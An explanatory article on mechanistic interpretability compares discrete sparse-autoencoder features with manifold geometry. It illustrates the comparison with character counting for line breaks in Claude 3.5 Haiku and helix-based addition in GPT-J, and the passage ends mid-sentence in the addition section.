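# Should mechanistic interpretability describe neural networks by the geometry of whole populations or by discrete features?

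## Two ways to describe what a network represents

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal representations and computations. It studies activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word) or patch of an image. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers are usually most interested in the residual stream, a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. The information that a sentence is about tennis, or that the month under discussion is April, is somewhere in those numbers, and researchers need a vocabulary for describing where it is and what form it takes.

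Interpretability researchers describe what a network represents in two main ways. The dominant one breaks an activation into discrete features, each a direction with a strength, most of which are off at any moment. The other describes the shape that activations trace out as some variable changes, and treats computation as movement along that shape or a transformation of it. Researchers disagree about which should be the basic unit of explanation, partly over how networks work and partly over what "linear" means.

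### Features, superposition and dictionaries

A natural first guess is that each neuron stands for one thing. Some do, but many respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, a property that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space, which combine many neurons in fixed proportions. The linear representation hypothesis states that an activation is a sum of such directions, one per concept, each scaled by a strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it this way:

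x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here x is the activation, a vector with d entries. Each aᵢ is the direction for one concept, and each zᵢ is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly that concept is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that for any one input at most K of the n strengths are nonzero, and K is small. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would activate features for tennis, each player, a championship match and an event in England, and nearly all other features would be zero.

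Sparsity lets the number of features, n, exceed the number of dimensions, d. A d-dimensional space has only d exactly perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the small overlaps between them do little harm as long as few features are active at once. This packing is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The theorem doesn't establish whether large language models use this capacity, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

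The directions do not come with labels, so researchers have to learn them from data. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses an activation into a few active features and then rebuilds it. Its encoder computes the strengths as z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder multiplies them by a dictionary D, whose columns are the learned directions. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

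‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. Penalising the number of active features directly would be preferable, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. The sum of strengths is a substitute. However, an SAE could lower this penalty without switching any features off by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. To prevent this, designers fix the length of each column of D at one.

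In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*). By July 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* referred to a dictionary of 13 million features, which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thought was at least a hundred times too small to cover what the model had learned. Features in turn serve as parts of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour.

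### From directions to shapes

A dictionary might hold twelve features for the months of the year, one per month. That is enough for many purposes, but the list doesn't show that December adjoins January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the months came out in calendar order around a circle. If January is month 0, then month t sits near (r cos 30t°, r sin 30t°), where r is the radius. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that those models use the circles when they add months or weekdays.

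A circle is a simple manifold, which in this literature means a curved, low-dimensional shape on which activations lie as a variable changes. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The months need only one coordinate, the time of year. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the shape, which is two for a perfect circle.

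The loops that months form in real models need more than two dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces both the circle and its imperfections to ordinary text, where how often two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The paper proves that, given this pattern, a word-embedding model, which learns only from such co-occurrences, will place the months at sines and cosines of the calendar date. The strongest pair of coordinates completes one cycle a year and forms the circle. Weaker pairs complete two, three or more cycles and bend the loop out of its plane. The predicted curves closely matched those in large language models. Intrinsic dimension can also exceed one. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models hold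 the positions of stars on a sphere, where locating a point takes two coordinates and containing the surface takes at least three dimensions.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the first formula to cover such shapes:

x = Σ pᵢ, summed over i in S, where each pᵢ is a point on manifold Mᵢ

S is the small set of manifolds active for this input. A sentence about an April frost might contribute one point on the loop of months and another on a curve for temperature. If each manifold is a ray from the origin in direction aᵢ, every point on it has the form zᵢaᵢ, and we recover the first formula. The discrete account is therefore mathematically a special case of the geometric one. It is still an open question how often networks depart from this special case, and whether describing the departures is worth the effort.

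Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that the richer formula splits reading an activation into two problems, identifying which manifolds are present and locating the activation on each one. Sparsity suits the first problem but has no obvious place in the second, yet an ordinary SAE penalises every active direction alike. Fel and colleagues offer the formula only as a hypothesis about activations. Bhalla and colleagues are similarly cautious about the word "manifold", which they call partly convention and partly hope, and they treat the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption.

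Under the criteria set out by Engels and colleagues, the circle cannot legitimately be split into two features, a cosine and a sine. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. The circle meets neither condition, because the cosine constrains the sine and both are nonzero at most positions. An SAE is also unlikely to learn the two-feature solution, because the sparsity penalty is lower when it learns many directions around the circle, each active over a short stretch.

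A ring of discrete features and a true circle can look alike on a plot. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes discrete features that form a geometric arrangement because the things they stand for are correlated, and cautions that the result can look like a feature manifold. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a real curve. Engels and colleagues did find that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time.

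### What "linear" means

Olah's essay in the Anthropic update separates two claims that earlier definitions had combined. The first is that every concept has a single direction. The second is that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and scaling a vector changes only the intensity of what it represents. The months, which lie on a circle, can satisfy the second claim without the first. A month's vector adds to the rest of the activation, and doubling it represents the same month more strongly. Each point on the circle then defines a ray, and the manifold amounts to a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Olah judged that most interpretability work could accommodate multi-dimensional features with little change, but that a huge number of questions would reopen if features did not add and scale in this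 way.

A further sense is that a linear map can read the concept out. In practice the map is a linear probe, a fixed vector b whose dot product with the activation estimates the quantity of interest. The first formula does not guarantee that this will work. When the activation is a sum of features, the probe returns the sum of every zⱼ multiplied by the overlap between b and aⱼ, so the other active features interfere with the reading of any one feature. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions decoding requires. With k features active out of n, a non-linear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly as k². Doubling the number of active features therefore about doubles the dimensions needed for a non-linear decoder and about quadruples them for a linear one.

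A successful probe also does not show that a concept lies along one line. On an ideal month circle, a probe along the axis from January to July will measure accurately how near a month is to midwinter, but it will give April and October the same reading. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters since the last line break, although the model represents that count on a twisting curve.

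Researchers have used the linear representation hypothesis loosely, which has made results hard to compare. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions have varied between studies, and proposes that every claim specify the model, location, feature and inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

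### The precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early work explained perception by selective neurons, such as cells that respond to a face or an oriented bar. Later researchers turned to population codes, in which many cells jointly carry the information, and then to dynamics, the way population activity changes over time. They did so partly because experimenters could still decode task variables from populations in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. Advocates of geometry cite this history because interpretability seems to be repeating it, with features in place of selective cells. The parallel is suggestive at best. The SAE also descends from neuroscience, through models of sparse coding in the visual cortex,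 so advocates of features can cite the field's history too. The paper itself concludes more modestly that neuroscience advanced by breaking one broad question into narrower ones, each with its own suitable object of study, and that some individual units in artificial networks do have causal effects on behaviour.

### Who holds what

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the opening post of a 2026 research series, is the broadest statement of the geometric position. It argues that geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks, and that studying computation without them is like trying to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. As a demonstration, Goodfire's researchers trained a small model on mountain car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The model learned to predict the next image from the car's current state and a push to the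 left or right. Its activations fell along a curved string, ordered by the car's position. When the researchers fitted a curve to the string and moved an activation along it, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled, and where the line crossed another part of the string, the car jumped to the corresponding position.

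The experiment shows clearly why shape might matter, but a toy world with one moving object is about the easiest place to find a clean curve. The post also calls the evidence for curved structure undeniable. That is fair as a claim that curves exist, given the months, the years and many other examples. The claim that curves should be the basic unit is stronger, and it needs comparisons with features on the same behaviour. Goodfire grants that SAEs remain valuable because they break a model into features at scale and without supervision, but says they tend to split a manifold into pieces that look unrelated. Goodfire has a large commercial interest in the programme. It sells interpretability technology, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Bhalla, Fel and many of their co-authors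 work there.

Peng and colleagues, at Cornell University, defend the discrete position with a uniqueness argument. They treat features as basic units that researchers discover. Suppose the first formula holds exactly, with well-behaved directions and inputs varied enough to activate every combination of K features. Then no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer features per input, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many for some inputs. For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, that person would need this word plus another meaning "no sidewalk", and would have saved nothing.

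The theorem is conditional, as its authors stress, and they allow that such a strong conclusion might count as evidence against the hypothesis. The requirement that every combination occur is also hard to reconcile with mutually exclusive values such as January and July. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which linear features best represent all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some, and they find support for the weak one.

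Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, hold that the two descriptions are dual. A family of features and a curve can describe the same object, up to reconstruction error, and a circuit among the features can correspond to a transformation of the curve. For example, "four months later" could be a table of twelve connections from feature to feature or a single rotation through 120 degrees. Both describe the same operation correctly, though the table is longer. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax." But they also report that the geometric approach took a lot of researchers' time, that it works most easily for continuous variables the researcher already knows about, and that they made little progress on their own problem until they used features to find out what to look for. If they are right, the choice between the descriptions depends largely on how complex each one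 is and how much work it takes to find.

### Questions to put to any case

Showing that a network contains a clear feature or a smooth curve does little to settle which description is better. Hu and colleagues propose five principles that are useful here because they favour neither. All five reflect a warning that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. For comparing features with geometry, the principles can be reduced to four questions.

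- Is the object a hypothesis or an assumption? An SAE will return directions and a curve-fitting procedure will return a curve, whatever the network does. A researcher who finds a circle of months should check whether a few separate features would explain the behaviour equally well, and one who finds features should check the population.
- Does the network use the information? A probe may decode a variable that plays no part in the output. The usual remedy is to remove or alter the information and see whether later computations change as expected.
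- What role does it play? Damage alone cannot answer this. When experimenters briefly silence a song area in a zebra finch's brain, singing stops at once, but after permanent damage to the same area the bird recovers. Networks also compensate in part when researchers disable an attention head. A claim that a model rotates the month circle should therefore predict which month results from a given rotation, and it should fit with what the other components do. Hu and colleagues treat that last requirement, how the roles depend on one another, as a principle of its own.
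- What stays the same across training runs? Retrain the network or the dictionary from a different random start, and the individual month features may change while the plane that contains them recurs, or the reverse may happen. Whatever persists has the better claim to belong to the mechanism, and the answer may send the researcher back to choose a different object.

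## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described both ways

Line breaking is a useful first case for those four questions because Gurnee and colleagues (October 2025) explained it in both vocabularies. Much of the text that language models learn from, including old emails, source code and court rulings, has a maximum line width. A model can't see when a line is nearly full, because it receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters a token contains or where the margin is. To predict a line break correctly, it must count the characters since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, work out how much room is left, and compare that with the length of the next word.

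In the researchers' main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the unfinished last line ends with "also called". The text has just mentioned the element with atomic number 13, so the next word should be "aluminum". The line already has 42 characters, and a space, the word and a full stop would take ten more. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it.

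Gurnee and colleagues measured the behaviour across many documents by removing the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line of a document it predicted the breaks with high probability.

### The circuit of features

The researchers began with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each feature excites or inhibits the others. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million learned by a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one dictionary for several layers.

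On the word "called", the graph contains two features for position in the line, one active at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65. Other features, active on the newline tokens, encode the width of the line that has just ended. Together, the position and width features activate boundary features, which indicate that the line is nearly full. Boundary features appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the next word. A separate feature promotes the word "aluminum". Later in the model, this feature and the boundary features activate a break predictor, which is active only when the next word is too long for the space left. The break predictor raises the probability of a newline, lowers that of "aluminum", and influences the output more than any other feature in the graph. Haiku also has features that suppress the newline when the next word only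 just fits.

To find the rest of the counting features, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each character count. Ten features had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count, most rising and falling over successive stretches of the line. The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the features distinguish counts more finely near the start of a line. Neuroscientists have found similar patterns in animals. Place cells respond at particular locations, and neurons for number respond to wider ranges as the numbers grow.

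This is a substantial explanation because it identifies the variables and the order in which the model computes them. It explains less about the comparison. The graph shows that a feature for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and one for "this line has 35 to 50" together activate a boundary feature. A different width would involve different features and arrows, and the graph for one prompt contains no general rule connecting them.

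### The same mechanism as geometry

For the geometric account, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, to get one vector for each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The first six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages lie in order of count along a curve resembling a helix, and in the next three the curve twists in a more complicated way. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore one, and its embedding dimension is about six.

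The ten features trace the same curve. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from those features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. For most character counts, two or three neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths determine the position between them on the curve.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, build the curve jointly. Five heads in the first layer produce most of it. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, and the curvature appears only when the outputs are added together. One head attends to the last newline for roughly the first four tokens of a line, during which it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its default estimate is about 40, which it adjusts according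 to whether the tokens it attends to are long or short. Other heads do the same at different distances from the newline. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Other attention heads compare the count with the line width. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier one, and attends most where the dot product of the two is largest. Here the query carries the current count, and the key at the last newline carries the line width, which has its own curve. The researchers trained a probe for each value of the count and the width, then measured the cosine similarity between count probes and width probes, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the residual stream, the probes are most similar when the count and width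 are equal, but the similarity is still only about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform the probes, the highest similarity rises to about 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such alignment.

In effect, this boundary head rotates one curve against the other. If both curves were perfect circles, with count i at angle θᵢ and width k at angle θₖ, the head's score would be

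cos(θₖ − θᵢ − φ)

where φ is the angle of rotation. The score peaks when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, whatever the width is. That is the general rule missing from the graph of features.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku has three such heads in one layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output varies most when there are fewer than 10 characters left or between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but together they add up to a two-dimensional curve on which the counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced. The researchers correctly predicted, after finding one boundary head, that the model would need others to produce this curve.

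The last step is simpler. Near the end of the model, one gentle curve represents the number of characters remaining and another represents the length of the next word. The curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the activation contains the sum of one point from each. Because the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, a flat boundary can separate the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it is too long. Gurnee and colleagues took such a boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a token that precedes a newline against one that doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the error comes from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word. The researchers think the model must do something more complicated for words made of several tokens.

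### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single number that grows with the count, though seemingly simpler than a curve in six dimensions, would be inadequate. First, to keep 150 counts on one ray distinguishable despite noise, the model would have to make the last vector enormously longer than the first. Second, transformers normalise the length of activations before using them, which would squash the distant points together.

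The other reason is that an attention head couldn't detect when the count is close to the line width if each were a single number. The head multiplies queries by keys, so its score would depend on the product of the two. At a count of 40, a width of 80 would then score higher than a width of 45, although only the line of width 45 is about to end. In one dimension, a linear map can stretch or shift the numbers but can't rotate them, so it can't make the score peak where the count and width nearly match.

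The opposite extreme would be to give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This would be wasteful, and the representation of 42 would be no more similar to that of 43 than to that of 143, so a small error in the count would be as damaging as a large one. Ideally, each count's representation would be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions, but Haiku mostly uses six.

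The researchers use counts arranged around a circle to work out what the squeeze does. The similarity of two points then depends only on the angle θ between them, and any such function is a sum of waves:

s(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + c₃ cos 3θ + …

The constant takes one dimension and each wave takes two, a cosine and a sine, so the best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the two strongest waves. If each point should resemble only its closest neighbours, the approximated similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is roughly proportional to 1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ. Scaled to start at 1, the similarity falls to zero at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in Haiku's average activations, in their probes and in the directions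 of the features. It corresponds to ripples in the curve, because the faster waves bend the curve out of the plane of the first circle.

Ripples also arise without explicit waves. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In terms of features, ringing is the interference that superposition causes when directions have to overlap.

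Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves from the statistics of text. Their proof covers words with fixed embeddings, but Haiku has to compute a new character count at every token, so the proof does not apply directly here. Still, both explanations start from similarities that depend only on distance. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can add up such waves to approximate a straight scale, and that the error shrinks as more waves become available. This helps explain how a linear probe can recover Haiku's count so accurately from a twisting curve.

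The wave form also matters for the computation, because the boundary heads depend on a linear map that slides the curve along itself. In general, no linear map does this for a wiggly curve. A curve made of sines and cosines is an exception, because advancing the count by one rotates each sine and cosine pair through a fixed angle. Haiku's curve is close to this form, since sines and cosines account for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of PCA directions, which account for the most possible.

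### What the interventions can decide

A clear curve might still play no part in the output, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on it. In one experiment they deleted the main directions of the count subspace at an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline, and deleting random directions served as the control. In another they changed the count that the model perceived in the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

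new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three early layers and adjusted the previous word's count to match. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. Deletion and substitution had similar effects on the later representation of characters remaining.

The researchers also built what they call visual illusions. Some counting heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point for a line in files that record code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. A newline, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt, usually remained the top prediction, but a few strings, mostly associated with code, badly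 disrupted that prediction. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

These experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses the count and that the count is in the subspace where the researchers located it. They don't favour the curve over the features. Every average the researchers substituted lies on the curve, and the ten features can rebuild them all, so the two accounts predict the same results. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to push an activation off the curve, for instance to a point halfway between two distant counts, as Goodfire's researchers did with the mountain car.

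### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues use this mechanism to argue that features and geometry are dual. They expect that the structures models learn will commonly have both a global description and a patchwork of local ones.

The feature description is much longer than the geometric one here. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, each boundary head needs a table of 100 interactions, and three heads need 300. The rotation needs little more than an offset for each head. Gurnee and colleagues still regard any true description that researchers can find automatically as a considerable achievement, even with this added complexity. In this case, though, the shorter description also explained why one head would not be enough and correctly predicted the others.

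The researchers first tried to work without features, partly to test whether features were useful. They trained probes and patched activations (copied them from one run of the model into another). They failed to make progress because they did not know which variables to look for, and some of their probes targeted a blend of the current position and the line width. They also did not expect the model to store the width only on newline tokens, and they began with probes for a single straight direction, which was the wrong shape. They found the separate variables and their locations from the feature graph.

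The features were also hard to interpret. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the features on synthetic text in which they controlled the line width and knew every count. They suggest that better automatic labels might have shortened this stage.

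That dependence on known counts limits the geometric method. Researchers need a character count for every token to average the activations and put the averages in order, and a short script can supply those counts. Many concepts don't fall on a scale like character count. For the more semantic parts of line breaking, such as planning the word "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone.

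The duality also requires the features to cover the curve in an orderly way. Three dictionaries of different sizes learned counting features with very similar ranges, a division the researchers call "canonical". This consistency eases a known worry that a larger dictionary would divide a curve ever more finely without learning anything new. Some splitting still occurred among three features active at around 20 to 45 characters. One responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. The evidence concerns one variable in one model, and Bhalla and colleagues found less orderly coverage elsewhere.

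*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a less favourable reading. It classes the counting study as a case of "ontology mismatch", in which the units of the dictionary are a different kind of thing from the representation. Someone who examines one counting feature will learn about a range of positions in a line of text and may not suspect that the representation is a curve. This is compatible with duality, which holds for the whole family of features rather than for any one of them, but researchers usually examine features one at a time.

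### Replications in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have had to look for the mechanism in other models. The broadest attempt is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which covers the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the models represent character count along an ordered curve, and in the clearest cases three directions account for at least 94% of its variance. The signal peaks later than in Haiku, usually between layers 3 and 6. GPT-2, which predicts at most 20% of line breaks correctly, has a much less coherent curve than Gemma 2 9B, which predicts 78%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-410m is smaller than the largest GPT-2 but does far better.

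T-Tech's researchers also found SAE features that peak at different positions along the line, and in Llama and Gemma the space spanned by those features contains nearly the whole curve. The features' automatic labels often missed their role in counting, as also happened with Haiku. All of this evidence is correlational. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. When they deleted the three main directions at a line width of 150, the average error in placing a line break rose from 7.6 characters to 22.5.

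The order of the counts along these curves is a finding about the model, but the length of a turn probably depends partly on the range of counts the researchers chose. PCA tends to return waves about as long as the smooth sequence it is given. In both studies, the counts went up to about 150, and the helix makes one full turn about every 155 characters. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, the curve did not turn a second time in the same three dimensions, and the fit to an ideal helix fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18.

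Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used a different method to find attention heads closely related to the boundary heads. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with an exact number of words, ending in a given word. Patching activations between prompts showed that the model reads the target length at layer 18, where three attention heads respond over different, overlapping parts of the sentence. They then gave the model random strings of equal length and found that the heads' queries and keys lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. Probes built from the heads' outputs picked out many other tasks in ordinary text, including embedded tweets, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables.

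Dunefsky and colleagues did this without a dictionary of features, so features are evidently not necessary. But this counterexample is weaker than it seems, because Gurnee and Ameisen had both worked on the Haiku study and already knew what such a mechanism looks like. Features may be most useful the first time anyone studies a given kind of mechanism.

The geometry does not extend to everything that has an order. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Linear probes could partly read number size, but the average representations for different sizes formed no coherent curve, and none of the leading SAE features rose or fell steadily with size. Bassi and Tomar count bracket depth as a success because one direction holds over 90% of the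 variance. In one of the Gemma models, though, depths 2 to 10 have almost identical representations and only depth 0 stands apart, which looks more like a single feature for being outside all brackets than like a counting curve. Their interventions measured only how well a probe could still read the variable, so they don't show whether the models use these shapes.

Todd and colleagues, some of them Goodfire researchers, ran the most direct test of whether the exact shape matters. They trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to move its character counts onto an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. They compared the result with several alternatives, scoring each by the distance in characters between the model's first predicted line break and the correct one.

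| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Average error, in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Train on correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Train the counts onto an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Train the counts to give correct readings on a fixed linear probe | 7.9 |
| Train the counts onto a helix in random directions | 10.6 |
| Copy the helix-trained model's helix coordinates into the original model | 12.9 |

Training the geometry alone removed almost half of the error, which suggests that the representation of the count is connected to the behaviour. The evidence that the helix in particular matters is weaker. Training the same added weights to make a fixed linear probe give the correct count, without specifying a curve, worked nearly as well. Copying only the improved helix into the original model barely helped, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations. Training on correct line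 breaks worked best, but only raised the helix's fit from 0.69 to 0.73.

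## Addition: number helices and lookup features

One team described Haiku's character counting in terms of both geometry and features, but the two accounts of addition come from different teams, who studied different models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three open models place numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the following month, explains addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku by features, some of which work like entries in a lookup table for last digits. Both accounts concern sums that a model answers without writing out any working.

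### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models. Llama answered 98% of the sums correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. The researchers did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to analyse.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which shows the intervals at which a sequence repeats. The activations had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another component rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. The researchers combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation h of a number a:

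h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the straight line and two for each period T. The matrix C, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted by linear regression, maps these entries into the residual stream. With one period, the formula gives an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. With four, it gives what they call a generalised helix, made of four circles that share a straight axis. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so it has weaker support than the three shorter periods.

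To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, inserted an activation for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer (the score that the model converts into a probability) rose. Inserting the real activation raised the logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer, and inserting the helix's approximation of it raised the logit by 7.21, or 86% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Deleting the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as deleting the number's whole activation.

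The researchers repeated the test on five other tasks and compared the helix with the nine strongest PCA directions.

| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

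The helix does best on addition and subtraction. It falls behind PCA on division, multiplication and the equation task, so the activations probably hold further structure that those tasks use. The experiment shows that GPT-J adds with something very like a helix. It didn't compare the helix with a dictionary of features, so we don't know whether a few dozen features would have done as well.

### Adding angles

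On a circle of period 10, each step of one covers 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. The number at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 15. The other circles work the same way. On the circle of period 2, an odd number plus an even number gives an odd one. On the circle of period 5, the sum lands on 0, because 15 is a multiple of 5. On the circle of period 100, where each step covers 3.6 degrees, 25.2 degrees plus 28.8 degrees gives 54 degrees, the position of 15.

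The large circle already identifies every number below 100, so it is unclear why the model also needs the small ones. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) leaves this question open but suggests that large circles are imprecise. The numbers 15 and 16 are very close on the circle of period 100 but directly opposite each other on the circle of period 2. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a model scores each possible answer by how well it matches the sum on four circles of equal size, adding up the cosines of the angles between them. If the right answer is 15, it scores 4, while 14 and 16 score only about 1.1. But 5 and 25 score 3.8, because they share all three small circles with 15. The small circles therefore clearly distinguish the last digit, while the other digits depend on the large circle and the straight line. In GPT-J, unlike in this idealisation, the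 circles get bigger as the period increases.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name that earlier researchers gave to a similar procedure in one-layer transformers. In GPT-J it has three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. At that token, the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and fixed all the others at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. The model kept roughly three quarters of that performance when they replaced the inputs to the retained neurons with values from a wave formula.

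The gap in the account is the step that gives it its name. Rotating a circle by a fixed angle is a linear operation, but here the angle depends on the second number, so the model has to multiply:

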